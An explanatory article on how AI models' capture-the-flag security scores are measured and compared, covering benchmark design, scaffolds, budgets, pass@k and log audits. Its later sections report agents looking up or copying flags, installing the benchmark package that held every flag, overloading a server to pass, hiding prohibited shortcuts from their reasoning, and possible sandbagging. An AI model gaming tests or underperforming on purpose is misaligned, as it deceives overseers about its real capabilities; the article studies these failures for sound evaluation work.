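# Capture-the-flag scores of AI coding models and what their rise shows about offensive cyber capability

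## Capture-the-flag exercises and why AI models are given them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer security puzzle. Its author builds a system with a deliberate flaw, hides a short secret string (the flag) behind that flaw, and invites others to retrieve the string. The hacker conference DEF CON held the first widely recognised contest of this kind in 1996. Universities, companies and armed forces now use CTF challenges to train people in security and find those who are good at it.

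AI developers and government institutes also give these challenges to language models to find out how well the models could attack computers. Scores have climbed quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a rise from 27% to 76% between two models released three months apart. How well a jump like that predicts real attacks depends on what a model does when it solves one of these challenges, so it helps to go through one in detail.

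### From problem statement to flag

In an invented challenge called Sealed Record, the problem statement reads: "The town archive has put its records online. One of them is sealed. Read it." The solver gets the address of a small website, an ordinary visitor's account, and a copy of the site's code. The website runs on a server that the organisers set up for the contest. The solver's copy of the code contains a dummy string in place of the real flag, which is only on the server.

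The solver logs in and finds a list of records without the sealed one. The solver reads the code and sees that the program leaves sealed records out of the list. But the part of the program that displays a record checks only that the visitor has logged in, not whether they may read that record. The solver therefore requests the sealed record directly, and the site returns it with `flag{nobody_asked_who_you_were}` at the bottom of the page. The solver pastes the string into the contest's scoring page, where a program checks it against the stored answer and awards the points.

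The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The request that takes advantage of it is an *exploit*, code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should not allow. In harder challenges, the vulnerability is more difficult to find, or the solver must use several exploits in the right order.

The solver knew before starting that there was a flaw, that it led to the flag, and that somebody had already checked that the route worked. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 CTF challenges from four professional-level contests, includes a solution script for every challenge to prove that it is solvable. Someone attacking a real archive has no such assurance. There may be no flaw, or the flaw may lead to nothing useful, and an administrator may be watching the logs.

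### Categories and contest formats

Sealed Record is a web challenge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the higher-scoring of the two models above, the company sorts its challenges into five categories that are common across the field:

- **Web application exploitation (web).** The flag sits on a machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver has to break in over the network.
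- **Reverse engineering (rev).** The solver receives a program and takes it apart to find the weakness that gives up the flag.
- **Binary and network exploitation (pwn).** A program is running, and the solver looks for inputs that make it misbehave and release the flag.
- **Cryptography (crypto).** The solver receives an encrypted flag, or faces a remote system that guards the flag with cryptography, and looks for a mistake in how the author built or used the cipher.
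- **Miscellaneous (misc).** Everything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

Zhang and colleagues add a sixth, forensics, in which the solver recovers information from files and other digital traces. A single percentage for a whole set combines these skills, though they don't matter equally to an attacker. Discussing a different test, OpenAI notes that flaws in web applications have limited operational relevance compared with flaws in a system or its kernel (the core of an operating system). Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in the skills most useful to an attacker.

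Contests come in two main formats, according to CTFtime, a website that lists and archives them. In a *jeopardy* contest, teams pick separate puzzles from a board of categories and earn points for each flag, usually more for harder puzzles. In an *attack-defence* contest, every team runs its own network or host with vulnerable services, which it must patch while writing exploits against the other teams' services. Some contests mix the formats. *CTF Events* (2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, treats the two as distinct formats, each with its own scoring.

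The CTF scores quoted for models nearly always come from jeopardy puzzles. Zhang and colleagues drew only on jeopardy contests, and OpenAI's challenges are standalone puzzles too. Using standalone puzzles makes testing much simpler, since the target stays the same for every model and every attempt. It also removes the opponent, who might patch the archive's website halfway through, or notice a clumsy first try and lock the account.

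### Unknown flaws and known ones

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. A *one-day* has been publicly disclosed, often with a patch available, but is still useful to attackers because many organisations patch late. An attacker with a one-day starts from a public description of the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit, while an attacker who wants a zero-day has to find a flaw that the maintainers and everyone else who has examined the software missed.

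The flaw in Sealed Record fits neither definition well. The solver has to find it without knowing where it is, much like a zero-day, but the challenge's author already knows, having put it there. Some CTF challenges do use real vulnerabilities from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), and Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a few.

Evaluators also use "zero-day" in a looser sense, to mean that the tester withheld the description of the vulnerability from the model. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, has two configurations. In the one-day configuration, the model receives a description of the vulnerability. In the zero-day configuration, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it receives only a general description of the task. Both configurations use the same catalogued vulnerabilities, so a good zero-day result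 doesn't mean that the model found a flaw nobody knew about.

### Agents and scaffolds

By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can't log in to a website. To attempt Sealed Record, it needs a *scaffold* (some sources say harness), which is software that passes its commands to a computer and brings back the results. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*, which runs commands and uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

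Zhang and colleagues write the loop as three operations that repeat at each time step $t$:

$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The model reads its memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$, typically one command. The scaffold executes the action, which changes the environment's state from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and adds the response and the action's output $o_t$ to the memory. This loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. In Cybench, the environment is a container (an isolated virtual workspace) running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. The target runs in a separate container, which the agent can reach only over the network.

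A CTF score depends on both the model and its scaffold, and even small decisions in the scaffold affect what the model can do. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps and kept only the original prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, so by its tenth step an agent no longer had a record of most of what it had tried. They also compared scaffolds on two models, taking the best of three attempts at each of 40 challenges. With a terminal that could hold an interactive session, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17.5% to 20%, or one more challenge solved, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%, or three fewer. A difference of one challenge could easily be luck, and even three is weak evidence, but the same change seems to have helped one model and hurt the other.

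### Why evaluators chose these puzzles

A program scores each attempt by comparing the string the agent submits with the correct flag and recording a 1 or a 0. No expert has to read a log and judge whether the attack would have worked, so evaluators can run a model on dozens of challenges, many times each. The challenges also test whether a model can carry out an attack. A model that passes a written quiz about access control may still be unable to find the missing check in a particular website. Capturing the flag requires a working exploit, unless the agent gets the string some other way, which evaluators have to rule out.

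CTF challenges also vary enormously in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues rate each challenge by its *first solve time*, the time that the first human team in the original contest took to capture the flag. In their set this runs from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure predicted the results of the models they tested in 2024 surprisingly well. Agents solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes and, without hints, none above that. Those scores are now out of date, but the pattern shows why evaluators like the measure, which lets them compare a model's progress with human solve times.

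First solve time is only a rough measure of difficulty, even though it is given in minutes. It records the fastest team in a contest, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical professional would take. Contests also differ, and Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing times directly between them. OpenAI uses a coarser scale, in which an in-house expert sorts challenges by whether they need high school, collegiate or professional-level skill. Solutions at the upper two levels must chain at least two exploitation steps. By November 2025, models had improved so much that OpenAI said it would concentrate on the professional level.

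OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk behind the testing as large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, which a model might enable by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing their potential impact. Evaluators therefore want to know whether a model would let an unskilled person do what once took a specialist, or let a specialist do far more of it. Zhang and colleagues have defenders in mind too, since an agent that can break into a system can also test one for its owner.

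Zhang and colleagues argue that "carefully chosen CTFs can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking", though they grant that each one typically demonstrates a single skill in isolation. OpenAI is more reserved, saying that CTF evaluations test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills" and miss what turns a single exploit into a sustained operation. These positions are closer than they sound. A model that can't find the missing check in Sealed Record is unlikely to find subtler ones in a bank's software, so low scores on a fair test were reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret, because they remove one reason for thinking that a model is harmless without establishing that it is dangerous.

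### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes fairly precisely what evaluators are trying to forecast. It sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For cybersecurity, it defines two thresholds, High and Critical, and a model can reach each in either of two ways.

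| Threshold | Route through vulnerabilities | Route through whole attacks | What OpenAI then requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | The model automates attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and builds working exploits for them | The model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

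A *hardened target* is a system with current patches and working defences, unlike one built to be broken into. Either route counts towards High only if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up.

Read literally, the definition of High could cover a model that exploits one-days at scale, because it doesn't contain the word "zero-day". But in December 2025, OpenAI described the threshold as covering models that can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems remotely or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first route is stricter than the formal text, while the second is looser because assisting an intrusion is less than automating it. The definition of Critical is less ambiguous because it explicitly requires zero-days, across many systems and without human guidance.

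In Sealed Record, the author deliberately put a flaw in the archive's website, and a solver who found it was finished. A model at the Critical threshold, by contrast, has to succeed on software whose makers have tried to remove every flaw, without knowing whether any remain.

OpenAI's models have nonetheless moved through these levels within a year. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the 76% score, fell short of High in November 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised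 model for vetted customers. OpenAI is revising the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the definitions may soon change, but the Astra decision used the existing wording.

When OpenAI announced that decision, it cited exploit-development benchmarks and expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, but no CTF scores. But CTF scores had been rising for years before models had much chance of succeeding at such tests, and outsiders often have little else with which to compare model generations. When a new model captures far more flags than its predecessor, what does that show about its ability to find and exploit flaws that nobody planted?

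## Setting up a test whose scores can be compared across model generations

A higher score shows that a newer model is better only if both models were given the same test. Two scores from the same benchmark can come from different tests, because a benchmark is mostly a set of challenges. Whoever runs it decides how to grade difficulty, which scaffold to use, how much each attempt may cost, how many attempts a model gets, and what counts as a solve. Changing one of these can affect a score as much as switching to a new model.

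​

​

### Choosing the challenges

An early and much-used set, InterCode-CTF, consists of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023) specifies each challenge as an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The challenges are easy. Zhang and colleagues report that the people who assembled the set took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. Researchers still use the set for models small enough to run on a local machine, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

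Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) moved up to university level in *NYU CTF Bench*, collecting 568 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual contest. By publication they had checked 200 of them by hand, all from 2017 to 2023, since an old challenge can stop working when the software around it changes.

An impossible challenge lowers every model's score and makes 100% unreachable. InterCode-CTF contained several. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) drops 10 of its tasks as erroneous, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also leaves some out as unsolvable. A model that solves 81 tasks scores 81% on the original set and 90% on a cleaned set of 90. Both figures are valid, but a chart that used the first for an old model and the second for a new one would show a nine-point gain even though both models solved the same 81 tasks. Cybench guards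 against impossible challenges by including solution scripts, which show that its tasks can be solved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encourages the same check in Inspect Cyber, its software for building such tests.

Zhang and colleagues built Cybench from 40 challenges used in four contests: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCERT. All date from 2022 to 2024, which reduces the chance that a model was trained on the solutions. Using four contests also makes the set less dependent on one group of authors, and that dependence is a weakness of both older sets. The set has only 40 challenges because each was carefully picked and annotated.

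OpenAI selects its challenges from publicly available ones. In July 2025 it rebuilt the set, adding more recent challenges, balancing the types across difficulty levels, and removing tasks that were trivial or tested nothing important. These changes are all improvements, but they mean that scores from before and after the rebuild can't be compared directly. Suppose a model solves 22 challenges out of 40, or 55%. If the evaluator removes ten that every model solves, the same model now solves 12 out of 30, or 40%. The evaluator can make the scores comparable again by rerunning the older models on the new set. The rise from 27% to 76% is between two models that both came out after the rebuild, so the rebuild shouldn't account for it.

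Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish the set. Anyone can rerun Cybench, but Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't readily run the OpenAI or AISI sets. The argument for secrecy is that a model can't have trained on challenges nobody has published. Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, makes this one of its design principles. Its own platform is proprietary, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound. When a set is secret, though, readers have to take the evaluator's word for what the challenges contain.

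### Grading difficulty

The simplest way to grade a challenge's difficulty is by the contest it came from. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ranks school contests such as picoCTF lowest, university contests such as CSAW in the middle, and expert contests such as DEF CON highest. These labels are approximate. The paper's experiment, for example, took place at a university contest with more expert-level challenges than usual.

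Contest organisers also assign points. CSAW's designers gave each challenge between 1 and 500, based on how hard they expected it to be. But they set the points before anyone had competed, and the scale has no meaning outside the contest. Zhang and colleagues judged one of the top-graded NYU challenges to be comparable to a Cybench challenge that the fastest team solved in 45 minutes, while the hardest Cybench challenge took the fastest team nearly 25 hours.

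Cybench measures difficulty by first solve time, which at least comes from people solving the challenge. Its 40 challenges are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the slowest took 747 times as long as the fastest. These times don't change as models improve, and the wide range leaves harder challenges to test models on once they can solve the easy ones. But each time is for a team, whose members may have worked in parallel, and it could be long simply because most teams left the challenge until late. Challenges written for a private test have no first solve time.

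The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* associates apprentice tasks with less than a year of experience and expert tasks with ten years or more. AISI also gives a completion time to every task in its narrow suite, the self-contained tasks it uses to measure trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that over a third of these times come from timing human experts on the tasks, and the rest are expert estimates. The longest task takes 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and few of those have human timings, so the scale is weakest for the long tasks needed to tell the newest models apart.

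A score for a difficulty level also depends on who assigned the challenges to levels. If OpenAI's in-house expert moved some collegiate challenges up to the professional level, the professional score would probably rise without any change in the model.

### Holding the scaffold fixed, or improving it

An evaluator can run every model in the same simple scaffold or give each model the best scaffold available. Using the same scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, while using the best one brings the scores closer to what a capable attacker would get out of each model. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance *elicitation*, which covers the choice of prompts, budget and number of attempts as well as the scaffold.

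The AI Security Institute keeps a simple scaffold for its narrow suite and accepts that this understates what models can do. OpenAI, by contrast, gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a Linux machine with common offensive tools and let it work across up to ten context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The model moves from one window to the next by *compaction*, which means summarising its earlier work so that it can continue.

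A fixed scaffold can also favor one model over another. The interactive terminal in Cybench seems to have helped one model and hurt another, and a scaffold without compaction would hide an ability that OpenAI trained into its newer model. If the scaffold has to change, the evaluator can run the old and new models in both scaffolds. Those four results show how much of the gain came from the model, how much came from the scaffold, and whether the new scaffold helps only the new model.

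### Budgets in steps, tokens and dollars

The same limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) can disadvantage one model more than another. In their main runs, Zhang and colleagues let the model take in at most 6,000 tokens and write at most 2,000 at each of 15 steps, for a maximum of 120,000 tokens per attempt. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty response under the 2,000-token limit, presumably because it had used up the allowance on reasoning, so they raised its output limit to 32,768.

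Later evaluators have set far higher limits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports budgets of 2.5 million tokens for the lower two tiers and 50 million for the upper two, about 20 and 400 times the Cybench maximum. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) reran Cybench with a limit in dollars.

| Test | Limit on an attempt | Attempts per challenge | Score |
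| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU CTF Bench, 2024 | 48 hours, as in the contest | 5 | Solved at least once |
| Cybench, main runs, 2024 | 15 steps | 1 | Solved or not |
| OpenAI professional level, November 2025 | Up to 10 context windows | 16 | Chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds |
| AISI, lower two tiers | 2.5 million tokens | 10, later 5 | Average success rate |
| AISI, upper two tiers | 50 million tokens | 5 | Average success rate |
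| Cybench rerun, 2026 | $2.10 for most models | 3 | Average success rate |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses different budgets for different tiers, so it is safe to compare two models within a tier but not one model's apprentice score with its expert score. In its narrow suite, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep scores comparable and partly because the best models solve nearly everything without a limit. But AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a low limit can make the gap between generations look smaller than a high one would.

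Kassianik and colleagues allowed most models up to $2.10 per attempt, then checked the logs of several to see which challenges they would still have solved with a limit of $0.80. GPT-5.5's score would have dropped only from 94.0% to 91.5%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), would have dropped from 86.3% to 76.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 74.4% to 55.6%. The three models would have stayed in the same order, but DeepSeek's lead over Claude would have grown from 12 points to about 20.

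The order does change if models are ranked by cost per solve. In the main results, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 65.8% of the challenges at $1.43 per solve, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18 per solve. A limit on steps would have penalised a different set of models. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, so the 15-step limit from 2024 would probably have greatly lowered DeepSeek's score.

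Limiting each model's budget in dollars is useful for measuring what an attacker can afford this year. Over several years, scores under a dollar limit reflect price as well as skill, because a model whose price halves can use twice as many tokens. A fixed token limit is probably better for tracking skill alone.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so most evaluators run each challenge several times. The way they score those attempts can change how models compare. With one attempt per challenge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven Cybench challenges and GPT-4o solved five. When Zhang and colleagues gave both three attempts at each challenge and counted the best, the models tied at seven.

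Adding attempts makes an average success rate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, so AISI could go from ten runs to five without biasing its chart. More attempts do raise a score that counts every challenge a model solves at least once. Shao and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in five attempts, and could have expected higher scores from the same models with ten.

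*Pass@k* deals with this by fixing the number of attempts that the score refers to. It is the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a challenge. Making a larger number of attempts, $n$, and using all of them gives a less noisy estimate than making exactly $k$ attempts and checking whether any succeeds.

Suppose that $c$ of the $n$ attempts succeeded. Now pick $k$ of the $n$ at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to do this. The pick contains no success only if all $k$ come from the $n-c$ failures, which can happen in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways. The chance of picking at least one success is therefore

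$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If there are fewer than $k$ failures, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1. The score for a set of challenges is the average of their estimates.

OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12. For a challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts,

$$1 - \frac{\binom{15}{12}}{\binom{16}{12}} = 1 - \frac{455}{1820} = 0.75$$

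which is just the chance that the one success is among the 12 attempts picked. With two successes, it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{14}{12}}{\binom{16}{12}} = 1 - \frac{91}{1820} = 0.95$$

The success rates for a single attempt are only 6% and 12.5%.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 54% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 82% | 99.9% |
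| 8 | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Very different models can get the same pass@12. A model that solves every challenge in a set of 40, but only once in 16 attempts, scores 75%. So does a model that solves 30 of them every time and the other ten never. On a single attempt, the first model scores 6% and the second still scores 75%. Pass@12 is sensitive to whether a model can solve a challenge at all, but once the model has solved it twice in 16 attempts, further successes barely raise the score.

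Whether it is a defect to count a success in any of 12 attempts depends on the attack. Someone working on a copy of a program on their own machine can try 12 times and lose only the cost of the attempts, but someone attacking a live system may set off an alarm on the first failure. OpenAI itself uses pass@1 for CVE-Bench, because it wants that test to measure consistency and because defenders may detect an attacker who needs many tries.

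OpenAI also says in its system card that it takes pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one complete attempt, but it doesn't explain the calculation. It may have run several sets of 16 attempts, perhaps with different settings, and reported the best-scoring set. The formula above would then apply, but picking the best of several noisy results would inflate the score somewhat. Or OpenAI may have picked the most favourable 12 of the 16 attempts at each challenge. A challenge solved once would then count as 1 instead of 0.75, and the measure would be pass@16. The first reading seems more likely, since the second would leave no reason to mention 12, but the wording allows both.

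### What counts as a solve

Even when the answer is a secret string, a test needs a rule for what counts as a solution. Cybench gives an agent credit if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. Kassianik and colleagues required a submission but allowed three tries. Refusals can affect scores far more than these details, which rarely matter much.

Kassianik and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts, solved the other 11, and scored 9.4%. They ran it again after their account passed a verification check at OpenAI, and it scored 87.2%. They don't attribute the whole difference to the check, because other things may have changed between the two dates, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Claude Fable 5 refused everything and scored zero. In a plot of the first set of scores, offensive skill would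 appear to collapse between GPT-5.5 and its successor. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for estimating what an ordinary customer can do with a product. To estimate what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse.

Scoring a challenge only as solved or not solved also doesn't show how far an agent got. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each challenge into *subtasks*, a series of questions that lead up to the flag. For Sealed Record, the questions might be which file displays a record, what check that file lacks, and what the flag is. The Cybench leaderboard reports the share of challenges solved without these questions, the share solved with them, the average share of subtasks answered, and the longest first solve time among the challenges the model solved.

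In the original single-attempt runs, three of these measures each had a different top model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without help (17.5%), GPT-4o solved the most with the questions to guide it (17.5%), and o1-preview answered the largest share of subtasks (46.8%), although it solved only 10% of the challenges without help. The questions also contain hints, since asking what check is missing reveals that there is a missing check. With that guidance, GPT-4o passed the 11-minute mark by solving a challenge with a first solve time of 52 minutes.

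In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues gave agents partial credit without giving them hints. They chose ten challenges in which an agent has to take over a whole virtual machine. For each challenge, they used published solutions to list checkpoints, such as finding a service or obtaining a first login. The agent never sees the list. After the attempt, one language model summarises the log and another marks off the checkpoints the agent reached.

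In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so every model would have scored zero under the usual rule. With partial credit, ten models ranged from 5% to 35%. The selection excluded expensive models, so 35% is weak evidence of how well the best models available in 2026 would do. The top scorer was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76% on OpenAI's professional-level challenges. Here it had a generic scaffold, at most 60 steps and three attempts, and the challenges took several stages to complete, so the two scores are barely comparable.

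Awarding partial credit requires the kind of judgement that flags were supposed to remove. To check that judgement, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people mark each of 60 logs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The human markers reached 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans. But every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries scored below zero, so changing the summarising model between generations could change everyone's scores. The checkpoints also follow one published route to the flag and all count equally, so an agent can earn a fair number of them for early reconnaissance without breaking into anything.

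### How much of a difference could be luck

Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 challenges, or 75%. If the 40 are a random sample from some larger population of similar challenges, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points either way. The model's success rate on the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. With the 200 challenges of the NYU set, the margin would be 6 points. Evaluators choose challenges by hand, so the sample isn't really random and the formula is only a guide, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

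It is tempting to think that 16 attempts at each of the 40 challenges amount to 640 observations and shrink the margin to about 3 points. Usually they don't. Let $p_i$ be the model's true success rate on challenge $i$, with $m$ challenges and $r$ attempts at each. The variance of the average score is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{m} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{mr}$$

Raising $r$ shrinks only the second term, which comes from luck in individual attempts. The first term comes from luck in which challenges ended up in the set. If the model solves 30 challenges every time and ten never, the second term is already zero, so repeating the test leaves the margin at 13 points. Sixteen attempts per challenge would cut the margin to 3 points only if the model had the same 75% chance of solving each of the 40 challenges. Test designers mix easy and hard challenges on purpose, so real sets are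 usually closer to the first case.

The AI Security Institute's error bands for its narrow suite account for chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each run. The institute draws a new sample from its existing tasks and runs, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the result varies.

Comparing two models on the same challenges is easier than estimating either model's score, because both face the same easy and hard challenges. Suppose the older model solves 30 of 40 and the newer one solves 34. If the newer model solves everything the older one did and four more, all four differences favor the same model, which would happen one time in eight if the models were equally good. If it solves ten that the older model missed but misses six that the older model solved, the evidence of improvement is much weaker, even though the scores are still 30 and 34.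 Readers can make this check when evaluators publish the results for each challenge.

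## Checking that a captured flag reflects skill

An agent can capture a flag by breaking into the target or by copying the string from a web page, and it can score zero because the challenge was too hard or because the connection failed. To tell which happened, evaluators have to read the log of the attempt, often called a transcript or trace. It lists the agent's commands, their output, and whatever reasoning the model wrote down.

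### How a score can come out too high

A model's training data may include a test's tasks or solutions, which researchers call *contamination*. Contestants often publish write-ups after a contest, sometimes with the flag included, so any old public challenge is at risk. The telltale sign is a flag that appears in the model's reasoning before any command has returned it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. A model might instead use a memorized method and carry it out properly, in which case its log would look just like that of a model that had worked out the method itself.

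An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, in which case the log contains a search for the contest's name or a downloaded page on which the flag first appears. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched past logs from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found four successful lookups, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, making up at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a web search tool to a scaffold and ran it on NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying the flag itself. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which included every flag.

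Guessing hardly affects scores. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and none had succeeded. A guess is easy to recognise because nothing in the earlier output leads to it.

Shortcuts through the test itself are more common. Suppose the organisers of Sealed Record forgot to replace the real flag with a dummy in the copy of the code they handed out. A solver could find it by searching the files for the word "flag", without ever visiting the website. CAISI made a similar mistake by leaving a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read. The log of such an attempt shows the flag in the output of a command that only opened a file. Whether this is cheating depends on the file. Real intruders do find passwords that someone left exposed, and noticing them takes some skill, but a real target has no test configuration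 file containing the flag.

Tests without a flag can also have gaps in their grading rules. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability, but in at least 4.8% of logs the model passed by overloading the target server instead.

A faulty task can make the score too high by leaking the flag, or too low by missing a file. Lee and colleagues had to modify or drop 26 of 206 NYU challenges because of missing files, inconsistent set-ups and similar faults. Evaluators can suspect a fault when the reference solution fails or when every model's log stops at the same error.

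AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in some cyber tests in 2026, agents acted against the test or outside systems instead of solving the task.

### How a score can come out too low

A refusal is easy to spot because the log is short and ends with the model declining. Refusals caused GPT-5.6 Sol's low first score in the Cybench rerun. Tool failures can look similar from the score alone. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) excluded one set of results for Grok 4.20 because 18 of its 23 attempts had ended within six messages, 13 of them without a tool call. Keeping those results would have made the model look incompetent. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) also excluded a version of DeepSeek V3.2 because of a bug in how it called tools.

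When the budget runs out, the log ends, sometimes while the agent is still making progress. Lee and colleagues allowed about $3 per attempt, and the most common failures were reaching that limit, stalling, and giving up. Rerunning the unfinished attempts with a larger budget would show how many of them the limit had cut short.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging, is much harder to detect. A model might fail on purpose if it inferred that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Its written reasoning could reveal this, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it tried its best. AISI found that models often didn't mention prohibited shortcuts in their reasoning, even though these leave visible actions behind. Better evidence of sandbagging would be inconsistent performance, such as when a model misses easy challenges but solves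 harder ones of the same kind, or improves suddenly after a little extra training on similar tasks.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

In August 2026, Milner and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of this kind. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a small set called CTFTiny, and a set from the training platform Hack The Box. Three models were American (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). All six used D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans and passes jobs to others. An attempt whose cost reached $3 counted as a failure. Of 1,435 attempts, 47 were unusable and 1,056 produced a flag.

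For each attempt, software located the step at which the flag first appeared. A judge model then looked for an earlier step at which the agent had exploited the target. If there was one, the flag counted as the result of an executed attack. If there wasn't, but the flag came from the target, it counted as exposed. When a flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person decided whether the agent had derived, remembered or guessed it.

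| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived it by reasoning, as a human reviewer confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it from the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last three groups, which together make up 16.2% of the flags, unsupported. They also report a stricter score that counts only executed attacks. That score seems too narrow for judging skill, since a model that decrypts a short message in its reasoning has still solved the puzzle.

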